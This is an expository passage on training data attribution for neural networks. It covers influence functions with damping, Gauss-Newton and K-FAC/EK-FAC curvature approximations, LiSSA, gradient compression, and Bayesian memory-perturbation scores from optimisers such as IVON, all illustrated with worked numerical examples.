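The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the matrix before inverting it. This raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, we divide by 1.01 instead of 1 in the steep direction, which lowers that part of the score by 1%. In the flat direction we divide by 0.011 instead of 0.001, which lowers that part by 91%.

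| Training example | Gradient | Score without damping | Score with damping of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.001) | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | 0.495 + 0.091 = 0.586 |
| B | (0.1, 0.002) | 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.1 | 0.099 + 0.182 = 0.281 |
| C | (0.5, −0.001) | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 0.495 − 0.091 = 0.404 |

Damping can therefore change the ranking and signs of the scores as well as shrink them. Here it replaces B with A as the example with the largest estimated effect, and it changes the estimated effect of removing C from a decrease in test loss to an increase.

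Damping takes almost no extra computation. It has the same effect as a penalty on the squared distance from the trained weights, so the damped score estimates a removal in which the weights are kept closer to their trained values, mostly in directions that the data hardly constrain. The damping also has to exceed the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue. Damping of 0.01 turns an eigenvalue of −0.009 into 0.001, which makes that part of the score nine times as large and reverses its sign.

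Koh and Liang used a damping of $\lambda = 0.01$ for a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, whose Hessian was not positive definite (some of its eigenvalues were zero or negative). Because their training loss is an average, the equivalent damping for a summed loss would be $0.01N$.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* found, on two image sets, that computing the scores from only the steeper directions made them worse at predicting the outcomes of retraining. The flat directions therefore contain useful information, which strong damping suppresses along with the noise.

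### The Gauss-Newton matrix

Negative eigenvalues have a specific source. Let $u$ be the outputs of the network for one example, $J$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, and $H_u$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The example's contribution to the Hessian is

$$J^\top H_u J + \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_k}\,\nabla^2 u_k$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first term and drops the second. This treats the network as linear in its weights around their trained values but keeps the loss's curvature in the network's outputs. Bae and colleagues note that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in those outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) are. Adding any positive damping then makes it invertible.

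Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs their product. If both weights are 1, the label is 0, and the loss is half the squared error, then the Hessian is $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$, with eigenvalues 3 and −1. The Gauss-Newton matrix is $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The two matrices differ by the prediction error times the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output, so they are equal when the network fits the label exactly.

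*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) lists other cases in which the dropped term is harmless. The term is small in very wide networks, which behave almost linearly during training. In piecewise linear networks, such as those with ReLU activations, it affects only the curvature between different layers. But it can be large early in training, when many predictions are still wrong.

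The Gauss-Newton matrix solves the problem of negative curvature. Multiplying it by a vector takes about as much compute as calculating a gradient, but the full matrix is still as large as the Hessian. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) still describes the damped Gauss-Newton matrix as standard practice and needs further approximations to use it at scale.

### Solving for one vector at a time

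To compute the score, we need only the product of the inverse matrix and a gradient, not the inverse itself. For each test example $j$, we solve $(H + \lambda I)\,s = g_j$ for the vector $s$. The score of training example $i$ is then the dot product of $s$ and $g_i$, so we can use the same $s$ for every training example.

Finding $s$ requires repeated Hessian-vector products. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in direction $v$. A program can compute it without forming $H$, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient and with memory proportional to the number of weights.

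Koh and Liang used two methods to find $s$. One is conjugate gradients, which minimises $\tfrac12 s^\top(H+\lambda I)s - g_j^\top s$. It reaches the exact answer after at most $p$ steps and a good approximation much sooner. However, every step requires a pass through all the training data, and the method works poorly with small batches because of the noise they introduce.

LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm) is designed for small batches. Starting from $r_0 = g_j$, it repeats

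$$r_k = g_j + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde{H} + \lambda I)\right) r_{k-1}$$

where $\tilde{H}$ is the Hessian on a fresh random batch and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor small enough to prevent the values from growing without limit. When $r$ settles down, $\alpha r$ is the answer, apart from sampling noise. For a logistic regression with 7,840 weights, Koh and Liang took 5,000 steps with one training example each and averaged ten repeats. This made 50,000 Hessian-vector products, fewer than the 55,000 examples in the training set.

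Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the amount of computation for one test example as the number of steps times the batch size times the number of weights. Large networks often need thousands of steps, mainly because of the flat directions. In the two-weight example with $\alpha = 1$, no damping and no sampling noise, LiSSA sums a geometric series. The multiplier for the steep direction is correct from the first term. The correct multiplier for the flat direction is 1,000, but the sum is only 95 after 100 terms and needs about 4,600 terms to come within 1%.

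Stopping early therefore adds implicit damping. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that this damping is about $1/(\alpha J)$ after $J$ terms. In the example, this is 0.01 for 100 terms. Explicit damping of 0.01 gives a multiplier of 91, close to the 95 from the truncated sum. Anyone who reports only the chosen $\lambda$ may understate the damping in their scores.

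LiSSA also has a reputation for being hard to tune. Klochkov and Liu (2024) show in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* how to set the scaling factor, batch size and number of steps from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). LiSSA does not converge if the batches are too small, but the minimum size was modest for all the models they considered.

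### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Iterative methods repeat their computation for every test example. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), a method from research on faster training, instead builds an approximate Gauss-Newton matrix that is easy to invert and reuses it across test examples.

K-FAC first ignores all curvature between different layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. For a layer with inputs $a$, let $d$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight connecting input $m$ to output $n$ is simply $a_m d_n$. K-FAC then assumes that $a$ and $d$ are independent, so an average of products becomes a product of averages:

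$$G_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes dd^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[dd^\top\right] = A \otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix by that entry times the whole second matrix. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so only the two small factors need inverting. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its exact block has $10^{12}$ entries. The two factors together have two million entries, and inverting both takes on the order of $10^9$ operations, compared with $10^{18}$ for the exact block.

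The independence assumption can be badly wrong. For example, a layer with one weight might have an input of 2 and an output gradient of 0 on half the examples, and an input of 0 and an output gradient of 2 on the other half. The weight's gradient is always zero, so the true curvature is zero, but K-FAC multiplies an average squared input of 2 by an average squared output gradient of 2 and gets 4. If the large inputs and large gradients occurred together, the true curvature would be 8, and K-FAC would still give 4.

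Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) fixes part of this. It keeps the eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$ but measures the average squared gradient along each of them directly, which gives the right answer in both one-weight cases. The correction takes another pass over data, and for the million-weight layer, EK-FAC stores three million numbers. To include damping, we just add $\lambda$ to each measured eigenvalue. EK-FAC still leaves out the curvature between layers, and its eigenvectors may point in the wrong directions.

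In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion weights. They calculated scores only for the multilayer-perceptron layers, which hold most of the weights, and treated the attention layers as fixed. They estimated $S$ and the eigenvalues using labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Using the real training labels would have given a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which they consider a poorer substitute for the Gauss-Newton matrix.

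To test how much each simplification matters, Hong and colleagues trained networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian for, using 1,617 images of handwritten digits, and introduced the approximations one at a time. They scored the predictions with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs over models retrained on random subsets of the data. The table gives each step's share of the total drop in LDS for an eight-layer network.

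| Approximation introduced | Curvature error, 10 epochs | Loss of LDS, 10 epochs | Curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Loss of LDS, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of Hessian | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| No curvature between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Kronecker eigenvectors (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% (a slight gain) | 51% | 9% |
| Kronecker eigenvalues (K-FAC) | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

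A small error in the curvature can evidently harm the scores much more than a large one. Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues cause most of the curvature error and most of the loss in score quality. Their figures support the claim about curvature error in most settings, but the eigenvalues never account for more than half of the lost LDS. After long training of the eight-layer network, ignoring the curvature between layers reduced the LDS more than the inaccurate eigenvalues did. The networks they tested had only 16 to 128 units per layer, and they warn that the ordering of these effects may differ in larger models.

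The eigenvalue correction has less support from language models. Sindlinger and colleagues tested K-FAC with and without the correction on compressed gradients of GPT-2-type models and found no clear improvement. They used plain K-FAC to avoid the correction's extra pass over the data.

Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's in large models. However, their error bound assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are correct, and Hong and colleagues found that they become less accurate as networks get deeper. More computation can also reduce LiSSA's error, but not EK-FAC's.

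*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it with LiSSA-like steps. It rescales each step by the EK-FAC inverse so that flat directions converge faster. ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps. One step size worked in four different tests, while the best step size without the rescaling ranged from 0.01 to 1. ASTRA helped most in a convolutional network, for which EK-FAC needs further independence assumptions about different parts of an image.

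### Compressing the gradients

Once the inverse takes little compute, most of the compute goes to the training gradients. Searching a whole training corpus for influential texts requires a gradient for every text, and Grosse and colleagues estimate that this would cost as much as training the model, in the millions of dollars, for every query. One of their solutions was to search only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This is fast, but it misses influential texts that express related ideas in different words. Their other solution was to process many queries in one pass over the data. To fit hundreds of queries in memory, they wrote each query's vector $s$ as one matrix per layer and compressed each matrix to rank 32 (a sum of 32 products of a column and a row), which barely changed the scores.

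Another approach is to compute the training gradients once, compress them and store them. Projection methods do this by multiplying each layer's gradient matrix by a random matrix on each side. A layer of GPT2-small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million gradient entries, and shrinking each side by a factor of four leaves 147,456. The projection adds random error to every dot product between gradients. Keeping more entries reduces this error, but the size of the curvature matrix grows with the square of the number kept. With 147,456 entries, the matrix would take up 87 gigabytes for this layer alone.

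*LoRIF* reduces both kinds of storage. It approximates each projected gradient by one column times one row, so the layer in this example needs 960 numbers per training text instead of 147,456. For the curvature, it keeps only the $r$ steepest directions of the training gradients and treats every other direction as if damping were its only curvature. Memory for the curvature then grows with the number of dimensions times $r$ instead of the number of dimensions squared.

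In the two-weight example with damping of 0.01, if we keep only the steep direction, we divide by 0.010 along the flat one instead of 0.011, which makes that part of the score 10% too large. The bias stays small if the discarded eigenvalues are small compared with the damping. *LoRIF* introduces another bias by building its curvature matrix from the gradients for the real labels, which gives the empirical Fisher. Under squared error, an example that the network fits perfectly has zero gradient, so it adds nothing to this matrix even though it adds to the true curvature matrix.

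*LoRIF* processed 1,000 queries against 233,000 training texts in 7 seconds, while the older projection method LoGRA took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading stored gradients. The largest test used a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. *LoRIF* recommends using the available storage to keep more projected dimensions, which improved the scores more than compressing each gradient less severely.

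### Replacing the Hessian by the identity

Leaving out the curvature takes the least compute and reduces the score to the dot product $g_j^\top g_i$. TracIn, an earlier method, sums this product over several training checkpoints.

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, defend the simple version computed from the final weights. They argue that networks need heavy damping anyway, and that very heavy damping makes the inverse proportional to the identity matrix. Strictly, this requires damping well above the largest eigenvalue, but in the two-weight example the damping of 0.01 is only a hundredth of that eigenvalue. The dot products in that example are 0.501 for A, 0.102 for B and 0.499 for C. This is the same order as the damped scores, but A and C are now almost tied.

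Yang and colleagues tested the method on five image sets with wrong labels. They removed the 5% of training images that each method rated most harmful and retrained the network. Average accuracy was 80.9% with nothing removed, 81.3% with EK-FAC, 82.1% with LiSSA and 82.3% with the dot product. Averaging the dot product over five slightly perturbed copies of the network raised this to 82.9%. The experiment shows that curvature isn't necessary for finding bad labels, but it didn't compare any image's score with the measured effect of removing that image.

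The reported speed advantage also leaves out the time spent computing gradients. On one of the image sets, the dot products took 0.03 seconds, compared with 7.7 for LiSSA and 22.5 for EK-FAC, but the gradients took another 65 seconds. If all three methods need those gradients, the totals are about 65, 73 and 88 seconds.

Leaving out the curvature can also give qualitatively wrong answers. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. With the inverse Hessian, many 7s turned out to be harmful. Yang and colleagues add that the dot product of gradients is unreliable when the network is undertrained, because the gradients are still unstable.

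The dot product also has no meaningful scale. Doubling every curvature halves the influence function's estimate of a removal's effect but leaves the dot product unchanged. The dot product can therefore rank examples but can't by itself estimate the leave-one-out loss.

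## How does treating the weights as uncertain give removal scores during training?

The influence function assumes that training has finished, and computing its curvature matrix takes extra passes over the data. Nickl and colleagues wanted scores at any step of training, so they started from Bayesian statistics, where training produces a probability distribution over the weights. We remove an example by removing its contribution to that distribution. Several common optimisers already keep a rough version of this distribution during training.

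### Removing an example by division

The prior is a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before we see any data. The likelihood of an example is the probability that a given set of weights assigns to its label. Multiplying the prior by all the likelihoods, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution over the weights given the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

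$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(\mathcal{D}_i \mid \theta)$$

If each $\ell_i$ is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, as cross-entropy is, and the regulariser is the negative logarithm of the prior, then the training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the negative logarithm of the prior times the likelihoods. The posterior is therefore proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$, and the weights with the lowest training loss are the most probable.

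Each example contributes one factor to the product, so we can remove an example by dividing the posterior by that example's likelihood. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability $\theta$ of landing heads, and every value of $\theta$ is equally plausible at first. After seven heads and three tails, the posterior is proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, which is a Beta(8, 4) distribution with mean 8/12. The likelihood of a single head is $\theta$, so dividing by it lowers the exponent of $\theta$ from 7 to 6.

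| Flips removed | Posterior | Mean | Change in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(8, 4) | 0.667 | |
| One head | Beta(7, 4) | 0.636 | −0.030 |
| One tail | Beta(8, 3) | 0.727 | +0.061 |
| One of each | Beta(7, 3) | 0.700 | +0.033 |

Recomputing from scratch without those flips would give exactly the same posteriors. Removing a tail moves the mean twice as far as removing a head, because the mean, 0.667, is twice as far from 0 (a tail) as from 1 (a head). In both cases, the change in the mean is the prediction error (the mean minus the label) divided by 11.

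The division turns into a subtraction because every factor has the form $\exp\langle\lambda, T(\theta)\rangle$ with the same function $T$. Distributions of this form make up an exponential family, and $\lambda$ holds their natural parameters. For the coin, $T$ is the pair $\log\theta$ and $\log(1-\theta)$, and the natural parameters are the two exponents. A model is conjugate if its prior and likelihoods, as functions of the weights, belong to the same family. Multiplying distributions then adds their natural parameters, and dividing subtracts them:

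$$\lambda_*^{\setminus i} = \lambda_* - \tilde\lambda_i$$

Here $\lambda_*$ belongs to the posterior and $\tilde\lambda_i$ to the likelihood of example $i$. The subtractions add up over any group of examples, but their effects on the mean may not add up. Removing a head and a tail separately changes the coin's mean by a total of 0.030, while removing both together changes it by 0.033.

Ridge regression is conjugate too, if we treat the labels as having Gaussian noise of variance 1. A Gaussian with mean $m$ and precision $S$ (the inverse of its covariance) has the natural parameters $Sm$ and $-S/2$. The posterior has mean $\theta_*$ and precision $H$, the Hessian. Removing example $i$ subtracts $x_i x_i^\top$ from $H$ and $x_i y_i$ from $H\theta_*$. We derived the exact deletion formula for ridge regression from the same two subtractions, so posterior division reproduces it, including the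 factor $1/(1-v_i)$.

For the earlier regression through three points, the posterior over the slope has precision 6 and mean 15/6 = 2.5. Removing the point (2, 6) subtracts 4 from the precision and 12 from the precision times the mean. That leaves a precision of 2 and a product of 3, so the new mean is 3/2 = 1.5, which is the exact answer. The variance of the slope rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

### Optimisers as approximate posterior updates

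A deep network isn't conjugate, and its posterior has no simple formula. Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, approximate it by a distribution $q$ from an exponential family, usually a Gaussian. They look for the $q$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{L}(\theta)] - \text{entropy}(q)$$

The first term is the average training loss over weights drawn from $q$, and the entropy measures how spread out $q$ is. Without the entropy term, $q$ would shrink to a single point at the minimum of the loss. For one weight with curvature $h$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the spread adds $h\sigma^2/2$ to the average loss and $\log\sigma$ to the entropy. The optimum is $\sigma^2 = 1/h$, so a weight has a small variance if the loss curves sharply in its direction.

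Khan and Rue search for this distribution with natural gradients. An ordinary gradient step treats all parameter changes of the same size as equally large. That is a poor measure for distributions, because moving the mean by 1 hardly alters a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100 but completely changes one with a standard deviation of 0.01. The natural gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix of $q$, which measures how fast $q$ changes with its parameters. Let $\tilde g_j(\lambda)$ be the natural gradient of the average loss on example $j$, with $j = 0$ for the regulariser. The Bayesian learning rule is then

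$$\lambda_t = (1-\rho)\,\lambda_{t-1} - \rho\sum_{j=0}^{N}\tilde g_j(\lambda_{t-1})$$

where $\rho$ is the learning rate. Each example adds its own term to the natural parameters, just as a likelihood would. We can therefore read every step as an application of Bayes' rule in which $-\rho\,\tilde g_j$ holds the natural parameters of an approximate likelihood for example $j$. In the coin and ridge regression models, $-\tilde g_j$ equals $\tilde\lambda_j$, and a single step with $\rho = 1$ gives the exact posterior.

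For a Gaussian $q$, the rule turns into two familiar-looking updates:

$$S_t = (1-\rho)S_{t-1} + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla^2\mathcal{L}], \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} - \rho\,S_t^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla\mathcal{L}]$$

The precision is a running average of the Hessian, and the mean moves along the gradient divided by the precision. If we evaluate the derivatives at the mean instead of averaging them over $q$, we get the online Newton optimiser. Setting $\rho = 1$ as well gives Newton's method, and fixing the precision at the identity matrix gives gradient descent.

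The popular optimisers RMSprop and Adam, which scale each weight's step according to its recent gradients, require more approximations. Khan and Rue list five, including small batches, squared gradients in place of second derivatives, and division by a square root. They do not claim that these optimisers work well because of their Bayesian derivation. But the approximations matter for removal scores, because each one gives us less reason to treat the optimiser's scaling factors as the precision of a posterior.

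### The Memory-Perturbation Equation

Nickl and colleagues apply posterior division to this approximate distribution. To remove a set $\mathcal{M}$ of examples at step $t$, they divide $q_t$ by the approximate likelihoods of those examples. The result is the Memory-Perturbation Equation (MPE):

$$\hat\lambda_t^{\setminus\mathcal{M}} - \lambda_t = \rho\sum_{j\in\mathcal{M}}\tilde g_j(\lambda_t)$$

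The estimated change in the natural parameters is the sum of the removed examples' natural gradients. It amounts to a training step on those examples in the reverse direction.

In practice they mostly set $\rho$ to 1, because this choice is exact for conjugate models. Another possible reason is that once $\lambda$ stops changing at the end of training, the learning rule reduces to $\lambda_* = -\sum_j\tilde g_j(\lambda_*)$, so each example's share of the final parameters is $-\tilde g_j(\lambda_*)$, whatever the learning rate was. Subtracting that share would be exact if the other examples' shares stayed the same. They do in a conjugate model, but in a network they depend on the weights and change when the weights do.

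For a Gaussian, the equation with $\rho = 1$ gives the following change in the mean when we remove one example:

$$\hat m_t^{\setminus i} - m_t = \left(S_t - \mathbb{E}_q[\nabla^2\ell_i]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla\ell_i]$$

Laplace's method approximates the posterior of a trained network by a Gaussian with mean $\theta_*$ and precision $H$. If we also evaluate the derivatives at the mean, the right-hand side becomes $(H - \nabla^2\ell_i)^{-1}g_i$, the Newton step on the remaining data, where $g_i$ is the gradient of $\ell_i$. If we instead remove a fraction $\epsilon$ of the example and differentiate at $\epsilon = 0$, we get $H^{-1}g_i$, the influence function. Both standard estimates are therefore special cases of the MPE.

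Most of the practical scores are closer to the influence function. Nickl and colleagues replace the reduced precision with $S_t$ to avoid inverting a new matrix for every example. The replacement again leaves out the correction for high leverage.

Averaging over $q$ also smooths out kinks in the loss. The loss $\max(0, \theta)$ has no derivative at zero, but its average over a Gaussian centred there has derivative 0.5 with respect to the mean. Koh and Liang had to choose a smoothed version of such a loss by hand. With the MPE, the width of the posterior determines the amount of smoothing.

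### A score for each optimiser

The suggested score for the change in the weights is $S_t^{-1}g_i$, where the gradient $g_i$ is taken at the current weights. The form of $S_t$ depends on the optimiser, and some optimisers have no $S_t$.

| Optimiser | Curvature estimate | Score for example $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's method | The Hessian from the latest step | $H_{t-1}^{-1}\,g_i$ |
| Online Newton | $S_t$, a running average of the Hessian | $S_t^{-1}\,g_i$ |
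| Online Newton (diagonal), iBLR | $s_t$, a running average of the Hessian's diagonal | $g_i / s_t$ |
| RMSprop, Adam | $s_t$, a running average of squared batch gradients | $g_i / \sqrt{s_t}$ |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | None | $g_i$ |

When $s_t$ is a list with one number per weight, we divide entry by entry. To estimate how a removal changes the loss on another example $j$, we take the dot product of the score with $g_j$. For SGD, this gives the plain dot product of gradients that TracIn sums over checkpoints. For online Newton, Nickl and colleagues propose inserting $S_t^{-1}$ into that product.

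They argue that the score should use the optimiser's own curvature estimate because it reverses one optimiser step, and so should scale the gradient as the optimiser does. This is also practical, because the estimate already exists and needs no further pass over the data or separate damping. But the score is only as good as the curvature estimate, and Adam's estimate is poor for large batches.

Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3 for some weight, their squares average 9, but Adam squares their average, which is zero. Its curvature estimate would then be close to zero, and the score for either example would be very large. This problem doesn't arise with one example per batch. Consistent with this, Nickl and colleagues found that Adam's scores generally predicted test loss better with batches of 8 than with 32.

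The argument for matching the score to the optimiser is weaker once training has converged. In the four-label model, SGD and Newton's method both end at the mean of the labels, so deleting the 10 changes the weight by −2 with either method, but the SGD score is the bare gradient, −6. At a single minimum, the effect of deleting an example depends on the curvature of the loss, not the path the optimiser took. For their retraining test, Nickl and colleagues trained the networks with SGD but computed the scores with K-FAC, which SGD does not use.

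### Error times variance

We can now estimate how removing an example changes the network's output for it. For squared error and cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the output times the prediction error: $g_i = \nabla f_i\, e_i$. In classification, $e_i$ is the predicted probability minus the label. Treating the output as linear over a small change in the weights gives

$$f_i(\theta_t^{\setminus i}) - f_i(\theta_t) \;\approx\; \nabla f_i^\top(\theta_t^{\setminus i} - \theta_t) \;\approx\; \underbrace{\nabla f_i^\top S_t^{-1}\nabla f_i}_{v_i}\; e_i$$

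The prediction variance $v_i$ is the variance we would see in the linearised output if we drew many sets of weights from the Gaussian with precision $S_t$. The same calculation for a different example $j$ gives the covariance between the outputs for $i$ and $j$, multiplied by $e_i$.

Suppose a network outputs 2 for an image whose label is 0. The predicted probability of label 1 is 0.88, so the error is also 0.88. If the variance is 0.5, multiplying it by the error gives an estimated change in the output of 0.44. Training without the image would therefore give an estimated output of 2.44 and a probability of 0.92, and the loss on the image would rise from 2.13 to 2.52. Since a variance is never negative, removing an image never moves its estimated output toward its label, so the estimated self-effect on the loss is never negative.

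A large score needs both a large error and a large variance. The following numbers use linear regression, where $v_i$ is the leverage and we can compare the product with the exact change, $v_i e_i/(1-v_i)$:

| Kind of example | Error | Variance | Error × variance | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and well predicted | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Wrong label among many similar examples | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
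| Unusual but well fitted | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Unusual and badly fitted | 2 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 18.0 |

- **Low error, low variance:** Other examples already determine the prediction, and removing this one changes almost nothing.
- **High error, low variance:** The network gets the label wrong, but the many similar examples hold the prediction in place. A wrong label may therefore have a small effect.
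- **Low error, high variance:** The low error may depend on the example itself. The product is small because the network has fitted the label, yet removing the example could undo the fit.
- **High error, high variance:** Few other examples constrain the prediction, and the network still hasn't fitted the label. These examples receive the largest scores.

The low-error, high-variance case is the most misleading, as it was for linear models with more weights than examples. A network that fits nearly all its training labels has small errors on almost every training example, so this case may be common late in training.

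Because the scores are available at every step, researchers can watch them change during training. For a small image network trained on Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures), Nickl and colleagues found that the scores became concentrated on a small fraction of the examples as training progressed. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) looked at the scores of ImageNet photographs labelled "great white shark" after 50 and 100 epochs. The photographs with low scores showed typical sharks, while in one with a high score, a woman's face was more prominent than the shark. These pictures make the scores look plausible, but the experiment did not remove any of them and retrain the network.

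### Learning a variance for every weight

To get $v_i$ during training, the optimiser needs an estimate of the curvature that takes little compute and is always positive. Second derivatives take a lot of compute and can be negative. Squaring each example's gradient separately guarantees a positive number, but standard software computes only the average gradient of a batch. VOGN, an optimiser that squares the gradients separately, took 0.68 hours to train a small image network, compared with 0.38 hours for AdamW, a variant of Adam.

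Lin, Schmidt and Khan (2020), in *Handling the Positive-Definite Constraint in the Bayesian Learning Rule*, introduced an improved rule that keeps the precision positive. Nickl and colleagues call the resulting optimiser iBLR. Shen and colleagues adapted it to large networks under the name IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). Both versions store a mean $m$, a curvature estimate $h$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight. An IVON step works as follows:

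1. Draw weights $\theta$ from the Gaussian with mean $m$ and variances $\sigma^2$.
2. Compute the average gradient $\hat g$ of a batch at those weights.
3. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$.
4. Update the running averages $g$ of the gradient and $h$ of the curvature.
5. Change the mean by $-\alpha\,(g + \delta m)/(h + \delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\delta$ the strength of the regulariser.
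6. Set the variance to $\sigma^2 = 1/(N(h + \delta))$.

The curvature estimate uses only the gradient and the random noise in the weights. Suppose the gradient for one weight is 1 at the mean $m$ and the curvature is 4. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, a draw of $m + 0.1$ gives a gradient of 1.4 and an estimate of $1.4 \times 0.1/0.01 = 14$. A draw of $m - 0.1$ gives a gradient of 0.6 and an estimate of −6. The average is 4, the true curvature, but individual estimates are very noisy and can be negative, so IVON averages them over very many steps.

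A negative estimate could still push the running average below zero and produce a meaningless variance. The improved rule adds a correction to the average:

$$h \leftarrow (1-r)\,h + r\,\hat h + \frac{r^2(h-\hat h)^2}{2(h+\delta)}$$

where $r$ is the weight of each new estimate. With $h = 1$, $\hat h = -9$, $r = 0.2$ and a negligible $\delta$, the ordinary average would be −1. The correction adds 2 and brings the result to 1. To see that this always works, write $u = r(\hat h - h)/(h+\delta)$. The update multiplies $h + \delta$ by $1 + u + u^2/2$, which equals $\tfrac12[1 + (1+u)^2]$ and so is never less than one half. The sum $h + \delta$ can at most halve in a single step, and the variance stays positive.

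The prediction variance is then a simple sum over the weights:

$$v_i = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial\theta_k}\right)^2$$

For a network with many classes, $v_i$ becomes a matrix and $e_i$ a list with one error per class. We can compute their product without building the matrix by multiplying the gradient of the example's loss by $\sigma^2$ and measuring how fast the outputs change when the weights move in that direction. Training produces the variances but not the gradients for individual examples, so scoring the whole training set still takes a pass over it.

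Shen and colleagues report that IVON takes about as much time and memory as Adam. The two took the same time on the small image network. For GPT-2 language models with 125 million and 355 million weights, IVON took 23% and 19% longer than AdamW, perhaps because of the sampling step and unoptimised code. The IVON models were at least as good. A GPT-2 model with 773 million weights reached a validation perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. However, IVON does not work well with batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks. Getting IVON's variances for a network already trained with Adam would also require training it further with IVON or retraining it.

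### Where the approximations matter

Storing one variance per weight ignores how weights compensate for one another. Suppose two weights have the precision matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$. An output equal to their sum has a variance of 1.05, since the data determine the sum fairly well, while an output equal to their difference has a variance of 20. If we keep only the diagonal of the matrix, both variances are 2. In a network, this approximation could make a rare example look much like a typical one.

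The single subtraction causes a different error early in training. Nickl and colleagues define the target as the difference at step $t$ between a run without the example and a run with it. But the MPE subtracts only the example's current natural gradient, not its effects on earlier steps. We can compare the target with the MPE's estimate in the four-label model, starting the weight at 0 and training it by online Newton with $\rho = 0.5$. The precision equals the curvature throughout (4 with all the data, 3 without the label 10).

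| Step | Weight, all data | Weight, trained without the 10 | True difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.50 | −1.75 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.75 | −1.75 | −1.63 |
| End | 4 | 2 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

The true difference grows during training while the score shrinks. Using the reduced precision of 3 would make the final score exact, but the early scores would be even further off. A mid-training score is better understood as the effect of removing the example's full share from the current approximate posterior, not as a measure of how far a run without that example would have diverged by then.

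The size of the scores also depends on $h_0$, the value at which iBLR and IVON start the curvature estimate for every weight. The running average changes so slowly that $h_0$ can still affect it at the end of training. In the GPT-2 runs, each step kept 99.999% of the old average, so after 100,000 steps $h_0$ still had a coefficient of 0.37 in the average, if we ignore the positivity correction. For the ImageNet scores, Shen and colleagues kept 99.9999% at each step. Even with batches as small as 256 images, the coefficient would still be about 0.61 after 100 epochs. If $h$ stays close to $h_0$ for every weight, the variances are all nearly equal, and the score is nearly proportional to the SGD score.

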